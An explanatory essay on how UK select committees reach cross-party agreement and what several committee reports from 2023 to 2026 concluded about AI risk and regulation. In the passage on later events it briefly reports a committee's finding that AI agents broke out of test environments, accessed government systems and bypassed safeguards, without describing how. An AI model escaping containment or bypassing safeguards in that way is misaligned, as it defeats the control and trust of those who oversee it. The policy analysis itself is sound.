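# UK select committees and cross-party agreement on AI risk

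## What is a select committee, and why do its members usually agree?

A select committee is a cross-party group of members of the UK Parliament that investigates a subject, takes evidence and publishes a report with recommendations. It cannot make law, and ministers may reject its advice. Since 2023 several committees have examined artificial intelligence (AI), including the possibility that advanced systems will help people build weapons, escape their developers' control or, at the extreme, threaten human life. Although the members belong to opposing parties, they usually publish a report that nobody present has voted against.

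From that habit one can build an argument about why concern over AI risk might fare better in Britain than in the United States:

1. Select committees bring several parties together, and their members usually agree.
2. Committees in both Houses of Parliament have endorsed concern about AI risk.
3. Their agreement makes the concern legitimate for politicians of any party.
4. The United States has no equivalent, so there the concern is at the mercy of party conflict.

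The argument is a reconstruction, since nobody appears to have published it in full, though parts of it are familiar. *Consensus and Division(s) in Departmental Select Committees* (Holden Bates, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019) quotes Stephen Twigg, a Labour MP who then chaired a committee, calling select committees "the very antithesis of populism, polarisation and ignoring the evidence". The BBC wrote in *Fragile unity of Brexit Committee dissolves* that genuine cross-party agreement "is what makes ministers take notice". Neither remark was about AI. Both rest on the assumptions that committee members find it hard to agree and that they represent their wider parties, which need checking against how committees work.

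### Commons, Lords and joint committees

The House of Commons, the elected chamber, has had its present system of departmental select committees since 1979. Each one scrutinises a ministry, usually has eleven members and lasts until the next general election. Other Commons committees, such as Public Accounts, cut across departments. Committees of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber, cover themes rather than ministries, and their members include crossbenchers, peers who belong to no party. A joint committee has members from both Houses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which produced *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), has up to six from each.

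Until 2010 the whips, who enforce party discipline, had a large say in who sat on Commons committees. Under reforms named after the Labour MP Tony Wright, each party now elects its own members to its share of the places. The parties divide the chairs in proportion to their seats, and the whole House elects each chair from the party entitled to the post, so candidates need votes from MPs in other parties. Holden Bates and colleagues suggest that this draws candidates towards the political centre, and that committees may have become a refuge for MPs out of favour with their own front benches. In the Lords, a selection committee instead proposes names for the House to approve.

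All-party parliamentary groups, several of which have published on AI, are easy to confuse with select committees. They are informal groups of MPs and peers with a common interest, and they have no power to demand evidence. Outside organisations often run them. For example, the chief executive of Big Innovation Centre, which produced *AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025), also provides the secretariat of the all-party group on AI. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* came from another all-party group's inquiry, and in it the co-chairs thank sponsors including Zurich Insurance and EY for making the work possible. A select committee, by contrast, has staff paid by Parliament and can require people to hand over documents.

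### From call for evidence to published report

An inquiry begins when the committee picks a subject and publishes a call for evidence, to which anyone may respond. The committee then questions selected witnesses in public. Afterwards, its staff draft a report under the chair's direction.

Members settle the report's text in private. According to *Considering and amending reports*, a UK Parliament guide for MPs, they receive the chair's draft in advance and can propose amendments, preferably in writing. At the meeting, the chair first holds an informal discussion to see whether members can resolve their differences, and may then go through the text paragraph by paragraph, still informally, making any change that everyone accepts. If a dispute remains, or a member wants dissent on the record, the committee considers the text again formally, and members move amendments and can force a division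 (a formal vote). A member can also propose an entire alternative report. If the committee votes it down, the text still appears in the formal minutes, much like a minority report.

Outsiders can check how members voted, because a House of Commons standing order, whose first version dates from 1852, requires the minutes to list the members present and how each of them voted. The bargaining is harder to see. A consensus report is one that the members present agreed without a recorded vote against it, so the minutes don't show whether a member was persuaded or thought the point not worth a fight. The BBC piece advises readers to look for contested votes and for convoluted language, which may hide a disagreement.

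The committee publishes its report days or weeks later. The government must then send a written reply, called the government response, normally within two months. The Joint Committee on Human Rights prints that deadline at the top of its report on AI.

### Why members avoid votes, and how often they fail

Select committees rely mainly on persuasion, and their members believe that a united report is more persuasive. The political scientists Lynch and Whitaker (2018) note that unanimous reports have a reputation for carrying more weight. A minister can dismiss a split report as the work of a faction. Members are also mostly backbenchers, with no ministerial post to defend, and they will have to work together on the next inquiry. Committees choose their own subjects and can make agreement easier by avoiding those that divide the parties, as they often do.

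Holden Bates and colleagues counted every division they could find in departmental committees between 1985 and 2017. They found 2,447 across 18,049 meetings and 3,600 full reports, or 0.14 per meeting and 0.68 per report. The per-report figure makes divisions look more common than they are, because a few disputes produced many of them. In the 1993–94 session, for example, the Scottish Affairs Committee divided 44 times in one meeting over a draft report on drug abuse. *Unity and Divisions on Departmental Select Committees* (Lynch and Whitaker, 2020) found divisions on 9% of reports published between 2010 and 2019. Divisions were more likely when an opposition MP held the chair and when more rebellious or newly elected MPs were present.

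Select committees can agree even on contentious subjects. The Treasury Committee went from 2007–08 to at least 2017 without a division, through a financial crisis and years of dispute over austerity. Holden Bates and colleagues were puzzled that divisions became rarer from the late 1990s and stayed rare as the parties moved apart. They offer several explanations, including the 2010 elections for chairs and a habit of co-operation that new members learn from existing ones. Members may also have their arguments beforehand, where the minutes don't record them. Holden Bates and colleagues ask whether the system has too much consensus, which could lead to groupthink and leave important disagreements undiscussed. Lynch and Whitaker also warn that seeking unanimity can produce bland reports.

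Agreement among committee members on AI risk, as on any subject, is most informative when their parties had reason to disagree. It is not very informative when the parties had not yet taken sides, or when the members settled on wording too mild to offend anyone.

Brexit gave committee members reason to disagree. The Committee on Exiting the European Union had 21 members, almost twice the usual number. Its chair, the Labour MP Hilary Benn, at first persuaded both Leave and Remain supporters to back two critical reports, but in March 2017 that agreement broke down. The BBC reported that Leave supporters drifted out of a meeting on a 155-page draft that they found too gloomy, complaining that they had had no chance to shape its basic argument.

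After that year's general election the committee held 41 votes on its next four reports. Lynch and Whitaker measured the split with the Rice Index, the gap between the percentage voting yes and the percentage voting no. A score of 0 means an even split and 100 means everybody voted the same way. The committee averaged 23, equivalent to a vote of about 62% to 38%. Leave supporters all voted the same way in 38 of the 41 votes. The Conservatives, who included both Leave and Remain supporters, scored 48. An MP's referendum vote predicted their committee votes better than their party membership did. On the third report the seven Leave supporters backed an alternative draft by the Conservative Jacob Rees-Mogg, which the majority rejected.

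In *Select Committees and Brexit*, Lynch and Whitaker (2019) call the Brexit committee the most divided select committee of recent times, but they found that unanimity remained the norm on other committees. The Brexit committee had the same rules as the others, and its chair worked hard for agreement, with meetings that often ran for hours. It split because its members held entrenched views on a question that mattered intensely to their voters. If AI ever became such a question, committee procedure alone would not get members to agree.

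### What "cross-party" means in numbers

Parties get places on Commons committees in proportion to their seats in the House, so a government with a majority there normally has a majority on the committee too. The table shows the membership listed in three reports on AI: the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) and the human rights report already mentioned.

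| Committee | Governing party | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Commons science committee, 2024 | 6 Conservative | 4 Labour, 1 Scottish National Party |
| Commons business committee, 2026 | 7 Labour | 2 Conservative, 2 Liberal Democrat |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026 | 6 Labour | 3 Conservative, 2 Liberal Democrat, 1 crossbench |

The chair of a Commons committee votes only to break a tie, so the Conservative majority in 2024 was smaller than it looks. With the Conservative Greg Clark in the chair, five Conservatives faced five opposition members, and Clark would have had to decide a party-line vote. On the 2026 business committee, six Labour MPs outnumber four from other parties even without the Labour chair, Liam Byrne, so Labour could carry a report against everyone else. On the human rights committee, Labour has half the seats and needs support from at least one other member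 for a majority of the full membership.

When the governing party can win any vote on a committee, a unanimous report is notable mainly because the other parties' members agreed to it. On the business committee, those members are two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, who could have forced a formal vote, called a division, and had their dissent printed. Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, has no seat on the committee, so a unanimous report cannot commit it. The Hansard Society found that after the 2024 election, Reform UK was the only minor party with more than one MP and no place on any select committee.

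Attendance can narrow the range further. In July 2022 the Commons European Scrutiny Committee agreed a report with only one of its five Labour members taking part. Fowler (2022), in *When is a 'cross-party Committee' no longer cross-party?*, points out that this broke no rule, because the quorum was five and the committee's eight Conservatives could meet it alone. The Commons had adopted a benchmark of 60% attendance as part of the Wright reforms, but the committee reached it in only one of the ten sessions completed since 2010. When the science committee, whose membership was also cross-party, agreed its 2024 report on AI, all five members present were Conservatives.

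### How researchers reach a committee

Few MPs are specialists in machine learning, so a committee on AI depends heavily on the people who advise it. In *UK parliamentary select committees*, the LSE GV314 Group links a committee's influence to how seriously it gathers and weighs evidence, and acknowledges the common complaint that committees prefer political theatre. Members can also learn a good deal from hearings. In June 2026, Lord Holmes opened a Lords debate by calling for an AI bill, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord McNally then said that both of them had benefited from hearings on AI at the Lords Communications and Digital Committee (Hansard, 2026).

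Anyone can respond to a committee's call for written evidence, but oral evidence is by invitation and lets members press a witness. The Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) shows that it invited Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there, to the first session of its AI inquiry in January 2023. Both also submitted written evidence. In October 2026, the business committee used the order of witnesses to set up a confrontation. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the committee then put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Officials from the AI Security Institute, the government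 body that tests advanced models, gave evidence last.

Committees appoint a few academics as specialist advisers to guide them through inquiries. The Joint Committee on Human Rights chose Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at Birmingham.

The Commons science committee opened its inquiry into AI governance on 20 October 2022. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank concerned with extreme risks, and Richard Moulange, a doctoral student at Cambridge, submitted a joint paper as written evidence. According to CLTR's summary, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, the paper recommended building a stronger body of expertise around the regulators, considering broader and more anticipatory rules for extreme risks, and working with other countries on shared dangers. The committee published the paper among 103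 numbered entries of written evidence. Neither Whittlestone nor Moulange appears on the list of oral witnesses.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited their paper in its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). Paragraph 83 attributes to them a set of scenarios in which AI could threaten security: new biological or chemical weapons, unintended escalation between states and a weakening of nuclear deterrence. The paragraph is part of a passage on what the committee called the existential challenge, which also cites Osborne and Cohen, and a vice-president at Meta who thought that talk of human-level AI was crowding out other discussion. The committee did not judge how likely the scenarios were. In its conclusion five paragraphs later, it asked the government to address all twelve of the challenges it had listed, the last of which was the existential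 one.

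## What have the committees said about AI risk?

Between August 2023 and November 2026, four select committees published five reports that bear on AI risk. Three came from the House of Commons, one from a joint committee and one from the House of Lords. The Lords report, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), covers the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

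| Report | Evidence taken | Division or dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, interim report, August 2023 | 24 oral witnesses, over 100 written submissions | None |
| House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, February 2024 | 41 witnesses, over 900 pages of written evidence | None printed |
| Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, final report, May 2024 | 33 oral witnesses across the whole inquiry, over 100 written submissions | Unconfirmed |
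| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Ten oral sessions, over 70 written submissions | Unconfirmed |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | Oral hearings over four weeks, written evidence | Unconfirmed |

The 2023 interim report has the strongest evidence of consensus. At a meeting on 19 July 2023, five Conservative and three Labour MPs agreed the summary and all 124 paragraphs without a division. The Lords report contains no minutes or dissenting text. For the three reports marked "unconfirmed", it is safer to assume only that a majority backed the text, which is all a committee needs to publish.

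### One challenge among twelve

The science committee's interim report listed twelve challenges, with bias first and the existential challenge last. The committee introduced the existential challenge with the words "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life", and added that if this was possible, governance should protect national security. This wording attributes the belief to other people and commits the MPs to very little. The committee also moved quickly from human survival to the more familiar subject of national security.

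The MPs then reported both sides. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the government's AI taskforce, had written that "God-like AI" might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Matt Clifford, a government adviser, had said that models expected within two years could kill many people, though not everyone. Michael Cohen, the Oxford doctoral student, argued by analogy that rival states might still co-operate, since nobody would race to reach a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" if everyone understood that pressing it would kill them all. Against this, the committee quoted an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, who suggested that what sounds like bad science fiction may be just that. It also cited the government's view that existential risk from human-level AI was high in impact but low in probability.

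The committee left the existential question open in one chapter, but in another it described AI in a way that favoured the sceptics. It concluded that nobody should see AI as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions", and wrote that humans instruct a model and use the outputs. If that description were complete, there would be little for anyone to lose control of.

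The committee was firmer about legislation. Its Labour and Conservative members agreed that the government should include a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech that November, which would set out its plans for the next session of Parliament. Otherwise, they warned, the coming election would probably delay any new law until late 2025. But the bill they agreed on was not designed to prevent a catastrophe. The one provision they named was a modest duty on existing regulators to have regard to the government's principles for AI, such as fairness and transparency. The MPs doubted that anyone could enforce a pause in the development of advanced models, and suspected that leading companies might welcome regulation as a defence against newer rivals.

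### The Lords ask for less attention to extreme risk

Five months later, the Lords committee concluded that the government had become too preoccupied with a narrow view of AI safety. During 2023 ministers had set up a taskforce to build British AI capability, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and then turned it into what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). They also disbanded the AI Council, which advised on the wider use of AI, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall told the peers that the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied in a later session that the work remained balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed.

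The committee's view was closer to Hall's. It feared that Britain would come to depend on a few overseas companies, and argued that a country without a strong AI industry would struggle to keep safety experts. It recommended adding ethicists and social scientists to the institute's advisers.

The peers also worried about regulatory capture, which happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. Officials who lack technical knowledge may depend on a small group of industry experts, and the resulting rules may keep competitors out. The committee noted a complaint that warnings of catastrophe often came from the people building the models and distracted from copyright, bias and reliability. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the committee against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims about risk.

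Investors have interests too, and the committee acknowledged that some organisations might gain from playing down risk. Capture is a good reason to ask who is giving the advice, but it doesn't show whether the advice is wrong. The committee's remedies were suitably general: outside challenge to policy, public consultation on technical standards, and more openness about conflicts of interest. It had questioned Hogarth about his investments in AI companies, but stressed that nothing suggested they had influenced policy.

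To compare dangers, the committee borrowed a scale from the government's National Risk Register:

| Level | Economic damage | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1–8 | 1–17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

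The peers expected the most immediate security threats, including cyber attacks, terrorism and disinformation, to cause minor to moderate harm over the next three years. They described three routes to catastrophe: a biological or chemical release, highly destructive cyber tools, and the failure of infrastructure that depends on AI. Researchers had already shown that language models could identify pandemic-class pathogens and explain how to engineer them, although an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. The committee judged a catastrophe unlikely within three years but would not rule it out. McLean told the peers that nobody had agreed what the warning signs would be, which they called an "intelligence blind spot".

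The committee did not place existential risk on its scale. It thought it almost certain that no existential threat would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought they were one piece of the puzzle. He said they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not be certain that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix these shortcomings. That testimony supports the three-year forecast much better than the ten-year one.

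The committee's executive summary called existential concerns "exaggerated". In the chapter on risk, however, the committee conceded a remote chance of existential harm and told the government to keep watching. The summary was therefore more dismissive than the evidence justified.

Even so, the Lords committee wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, and wanted ministers to be able to suspend a model's release, recall it from the market or order websites to take it down. It thought relying on voluntary promises was naive, because a company's leadership could change overnight, as OpenAI's briefly had, and because Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese developers. The peers also opposed extensive legislation aimed solely at language models, which is compatible with these proposals only if a short, narrow law would be enough to put them into effect.

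### What peers made of the report, and how its forecasts have fared

The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, as recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The committee's Conservative chair, Baroness Stowell, maintained that its overall assessment looked sound and said that "we cannot afford to let fear dominate the conversation". But she also wanted better warning of biological attacks and destructive cyber weapons, and safety tests limited to the largest and riskiest models.

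Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the report, recommended the report to the House. He agreed that the previous government had focused too narrowly on safety, but also said that AI "could pose an extinction risk to humanity" and that superintelligent systems would be far more dangerous than existing ones. Baroness Featherstone, a Liberal Democrat who had worked on the inquiry, spoke about copyright. Peers could praise the report while rejecting its view of extinction, so its cross-party support is a poor guide to their views on that risk.

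Later events have overtaken several of the committee's judgements:

- **New kinds of danger.** The peers expected language models, at first, to make existing malicious activity easier rather than create new risks. By November 2026, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Those incidents are hard to describe as old crimes made cheaper.
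- **Autonomy.** In 2024 the committee noted that models struggled with tasks of several steps, and that highly capable autonomous cyber agents did not yet exist. Two years later the Joint Committee on Human Rights described agents that make decisions and pursue set objectives independently as part of its basic introduction to AI. The gap that Russell had identified is narrower, which weakens the case for treating existential risk as remote.
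- **Public concern.** The peers hoped that worries about existential risk would decline as people understood the technology better. In 2026 the business committee listed loss of control among the risks that may outpace people's ability to manage them.

Other predictions have held so far. Openly available models have spread, as the Lords expected. Nothing close to a catastrophe on the scale the committee described has happened, though its three-year forecast runs until early 2027 and its ten-year forecast until 2034.

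### A milder warning and a weaker remedy

The science committee completed its inquiry in May 2024, with a general election approaching. It concluded that existential risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored", and that most policy should deal with the present. Its tone was more open than the Lords', but its practical advice was similar.

The MPs no longer asked for an immediate bill. In December 2023 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, had told them that every government would have to legislate eventually, but that she did not want to rush. The committee said that the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators and voluntary commitments proved inadequate. It also said that ministers should publish the criteria for that decision and report to Parliament every quarter on whether they had been met.

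The government's approach relied on existing regulators to apply its principles in their own sectors. The committee accepted this but doubted that the regulators had the powers, co-ordination or money to do it well. Ministers had announced £10 million to help them. The committee calculated that an equal share for each of 14 regulators would be about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in the UK. Dividing regulation by sector also leaves gaps. The Royal Academy of Engineering had told the Lords inquiry that no regulator was directly responsible for matters that cut across sectors, such as a model's accuracy.

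The committee looked to AISI to test the most advanced models. Leading developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release. In April 2024 the news outlet *Politico* reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute this access, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet. The MPs said that, if true, this would undermine the institute's mission. They asked the government to name any company that had refused and to publish the company's reasons.

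Naming a company is a much weaker measure than stopping it from releasing a model, which the Lords committee had proposed in February. That committee called existential fears exaggerated, yet it had asked for stronger powers than the committee that wanted to keep those fears in view. A minister therefore cannot judge how much regulation a committee will support from how worried it is about the most extreme risk.

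### An AI bill argued from human rights

By September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted the government to act immediately, with a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It reached this position after examining discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Witnesses had told it about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, and about software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. Others described systems that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and cameras that scanned faces in public without consent.

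The committee bases its argument on how hard it is to get redress. People often do not know that an AI system has affected them. If they find out, the system may be too opaque for anyone to explain the result. Several regulators may each cover part of the problem, and nobody co-ordinates them. Developers can also pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find a fault or prevent harm. The committee proposed banning the most dangerous uses, regulating others according to risk, and placing responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

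The committee's reasoning had little to do with catastrophic risk. Its summary credited the government with reducing some risks to national security, then concentrated on people's rights. Depending on which activities Parliament classed as high-risk, a law based on the committee's proposals could restrict facial recognition but still let a company release a model that helps people make pathogens. Holding developers responsible might help with both problems. But support for this bill is not evidence that the members shared the science committee's interest in existential risk, or the Lords committee's doubts about it.

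### Ten gaps, agreed in four weeks

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that growth from AI depends on safety. Using OECD estimates, it said AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output, but argued that people would not adopt systems they did not trust. The Lords committee had worried that attention to safety was crowding out commercial ambition. By linking safety to growth, the business committee gave its members a way to support regulation without appearing to oppose growth.

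It concluded that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, was advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It cited the head of MI5 on rogue actors' interest in biological weapons. It pointed to the spread of Chinese open-weight models, which developers cannot easily control once users have downloaded them. The summary contains no probabilities, time horizons or references to extinction.

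The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for managing AI risk. Four concern information. The government has no legal right of access to models, developers' safety claims are not independently verified, and developers don't have to provide safety evidence before release or report incidents. Three concern control. Britain lacks adequate limits on how companies train and use models internally, the power to restrict or halt deployment, and safeguards for irreversible releases. The other three are the lack of agreed limits on acceptable harm, inadequate liability and redress, and weak protection for whistleblowers.

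To close them, the committee recommended targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and international co-operation. It also began gathering evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. In May 2024 the science committee had thought a global regime might be neither realistic nor desirable.

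Members agreed the report on 10 November 2026, four weeks after the first hearing, which was with the former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The science committee had held six days of hearings over four months before its interim report. The human rights committee took about fourteen months from launch to publication.

The inquiry's speed matters little for most of the ten gaps. For example, a lawyer can establish fairly quickly whether ministers have the power to halt a model's deployment. Speed matters more for the claim that AI is developing faster than people's ability to manage it, which is harder to measure and more open to dispute. For that claim the committee cited oral answers to five questions, all among the first 23 in the inquiry. Those answers are probably from the former employees, since the committee had planned to hear them first. They had worked inside the companies, but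 they left because of safety concerns and may not be typical of the staff. Four weeks gave the committee little time to commission its own analysis or recall witnesses whose accounts conflicted. It did have some earlier evidence, including a hearing on AI and work in April, and it can still test the claim in later reports, since it described this one as the first in a series.

### What the agreement has supported

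The Lords report of 2024 is awkward for the argument that committees make concern about AI risk legitimate. If cross-party agreement gives a judgement authority, it gave authority to the peers' view that existential concerns were exaggerated. A minister could have quoted the peers that year to justify paying less attention to extreme risk, and can now quote the business committee to justify seeking the power to stop a dangerous model.

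A defender of the committees could argue, with some justification, that they changed their views as the technology changed. The business committee had real incidents to consider, while the science committee in 2023 was weighing predictions. But the Lords and human rights reports differ as much because of their subjects as because of their dates. A reader in 2024 could not have known which agreed judgement would last, and would have had to look at the evidence to decide between them, since both had the backing of a cross-party committee.

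The committees agree more on what to do about AI risk than on how worried to be. No committee was content to rely on voluntary promises indefinitely. In February 2024 the Lords committee called for a power to suspend a model's release, and in November 2026 the business committee identified the lack of a power to halt deployment as a gap. Members who disagree about extinction can still support such a power, because they may want it in cases involving a cyber attack or a biological weapon.

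## Does a committee's agreement change what others think or do?

Britain still has no law that lets ministers halt the release of a dangerous AI model, almost three years after the Lords committee proposed one. By that measure, the committees have failed to persuade the government. They can also affect policy indirectly, by influencing politicians outside the committees or changing what voters think. Researchers have counted how often ministers accept recommendations, but they know less about the effect on other politicians and very little about the effect on the public.

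### Ministers accept about 40% of recommendations

The best-known study is *Selective Influence* (2011), in which Meg Russell and Meghan Benton followed seven Commons committees between 1997 and 2010 and compared their recommendations with the government's replies. Ministers accept about 40% of what departmental committees recommend. An LSE blog post gave a similar figure for seventeen committee reports on how existing Acts were working. The government accepted 39% of the recommendations at least in part, rejected 36% at least in part, gave no clear verdict on 13% and did not respond to the other 12%.

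An acceptance rate is a poor measure of persuasion. Ministers may accept a recommendation because officials were already planning to do what it proposed. According to the blog post, committee staff said they sometimes consider the government's likely response before recommending something, so a high rate may only mean that a committee asked for little. The rate can also understate influence, because a government may reject an idea and adopt it years later.

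Departments also don't always carry out the recommendations that ministers accept. Elston and Zhang's *Does government implement recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee?* followed 524 actions that ministers accepted in 2010–12 from that committee, which examines public spending. By November 2020, departments had reported 93.7% of them as done. But departments certify their own progress, and Elston and Zhang found signs that some had exaggerated it. The Department of Health, for example, promised a new appeals system for people who manage their own social care budgets. It revised its timetable three times, then marked the action as complete without creating the system.

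Departments acted most quickly and thoroughly on recommendations about internal management, guidance and the supervision of public bodies. An AI law is a much larger undertaking, because ministers have to find parliamentary time for it and win votes in both Houses. Even the Public Accounts Committee's good record is therefore weak evidence of whether the government will act on the AI committees' main requests.

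Ministers accept nearly 90% of the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations, more than twice the rate for departmental committees. Departmental committees agree most of their reports without a vote, so unity can't explain much of the gap. The Public Accounts Committee has other advantages. The National Audit Office supports its work, the Treasury shares its interest in value for money, and the most senior civil servant in each department must answer personally for spending.

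Lynch and Whitaker made a more direct comparison by adapting Russell and Benton's method to recommendations on Brexit. The government partly accepted most of them. It was more likely to accept recommendations that involved smaller changes, and this mattered more than whether members had divided over them. This finding counts against the belief, common among committee members, that a united report is more persuasive. It also suggests that unanimous reports may look more successful than they are, since members often reach agreement by asking for less.

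Brexit was an unusual subject, on which ministers had strong commitments of their own. Agreement might matter more on AI, where the parties' positions are less settled, but nobody appears to have checked. Witnesses at a UK Parliament hearing about Lords committees also said that nobody had studied those committees' influence in the way that researchers had studied the Commons.

### Other politicians and the public

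Select committees seem to influence fellow parliamentarians more than their formal powers would suggest. Line-by-line scrutiny of legislation normally happens elsewhere, but *The Role of Select Committees*, a study of 12 bills, found that select committees had extensive influence on them. They helped to set the agenda, informed members, shaped debates and encouraged amendments. Much of this influence depends on there being a bill to amend, and on frontier AI, committees have first had to argue for one.

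According to the magazine Prospect, MPs have generally respected committee reports even when they disagreed with them, but Brexit strained that habit. The Brexit committee concluded that Theresa May had no evidence for her claim that leaving the EU without a deal was better than a bad deal. The Independent's *Tory MPs refuse to accept findings on Brexit* reports that pro-Brexit Conservatives rejected the finding even though it came from their own committee, so the report did little to persuade MPs who had already taken a side.

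Politicians outside the committees have often raised AI risks in response to researchers, companies and the press. In a Commons exchange in May 2026 recorded by Westminster Brief, an MP asked for enforceable international standards, citing warnings about existential risk from scientists, industry figures and Nobel laureates. In September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a newspaper report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the exchange also followed a warning about human extinction from an Anthropic researcher. Both politicians spoke before the business committee had reported, although committees may have made such questions more respectable.

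The effect on the public is even harder to establish. Political scientists have run experiments in which people learn that one or more parties support a policy, but none appears to have tested a select committee's report on AI. A suitable experiment would show all participants the same proposal, such as a power to halt a model's release, and vary only whether they were told that a unanimous committee, a single party or nobody had endorsed it. The difference in support between the groups would measure what the committee's agreement added.

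A committee's agreement may have only a small effect, because most voters will never read its report and the backbenchers who agree it do not speak for their party leaders. A poll that found equal concern about AI among Labour and Conservative voters would not show whether committees had contributed to it.

### Replies, but no AI law

The government has a better record of replying to committees on AI than of doing what they asked.

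| Report | Published | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| Science committee, interim | 31 August 2023 | Published 16 November 2023 |
| Lords committee | 2 February 2024 | Published 2 May 2024 |
| Science committee, final | 28 May 2024 | Left to the government elected that July |
| Human rights committee | 14 September 2026 | Due 14 November 2026; unconfirmed |
| Business committee | 18 November 2026 | Due 18 January 2027 |

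The government's first reply came too late to have much practical value. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked for an AI bill in the King's Speech of 7 November 2023, but the government did not include one. It published its formal response nine days later, according to the committee's inquiry record.

A select committee can keep questioning ministers after it reports, but they are not obliged to agree with it. The Lords committee waited three months for the UK government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024), a month longer than the normal limit. UK Parliament's *Large language models* lists the letters that followed. The committee's chair wrote back to Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, on the day the response appeared, and received another letter two weeks later. In October, after the change of government,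 the chair wrote to the department's most senior official.

Labour came closer to promising a law. In its first King's Speech, in July 2024, it said it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it listed no AI bill. By September 2026 Parliament was in a new session and the Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for an AI bill. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI and that AISI still relied on companies' voluntary co-operation.

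Ministers became more open to legislation during 2026. In April, Narayan (2026), then a junior science minister, maintained in a written answer headed *Artificial Intelligence* that regulators should deal with nearly all AI at the point of use, for example by regulating a medical tool as a medical tool rather than regulating the model underneath it. In May, a minister told MPs that rules of this kind already applied, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government powers over previously unregulated chatbots.

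By September Kanishka Narayan was Minister for Artificial Intelligence and attended Cabinet. Byrne wrote to him on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. A week later Narayan (2026) replied that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*. He did not commit to any specific measure or rule any out. On 12 October he went a little further in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He compared the present to 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them.

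That speech came five weeks before the business committee published its report, so the report can't have caused the change in tone. Byrne's letter might have contributed, as might the incidents of that summer and the warnings from AI companies' staff, which Narayan mentioned in the speech. His new wording was also compatible with the old policy, since a government can regulate most AI at the point of use and still legislate for a few frontier models.

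### Elections and reorganised departments

Committees cannot make a government act on their recommendations, and ministers control most of the debating time in the Commons. Even arranging a meeting can be slow. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. In September it complained that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months.

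Elections make it harder for Commons committees to follow up their reports. These committees lose their members when Parliament dissolves, so the MPs who agreed the science committee's final report in May 2024 could not question ministers as a committee about the government's reply. Labour's Dame Chi Onwurah replaced Greg Clark, a Conservative, as chair. A new committee can pursue an old report, but its members did not hear the original evidence and may prefer to start their own inquiries. The Lords committee could carry on after the change of government because the Lords does not face elections.

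Ministers and departments change too. Donelan answered the committees in 2023 and 2024. On 8 July 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee put 105 questions to a later science secretary, Liz Kendall, and her most senior official. That month the government merged their department into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan, who had been a science minister, now worked across the new department and the Cabinet Office.

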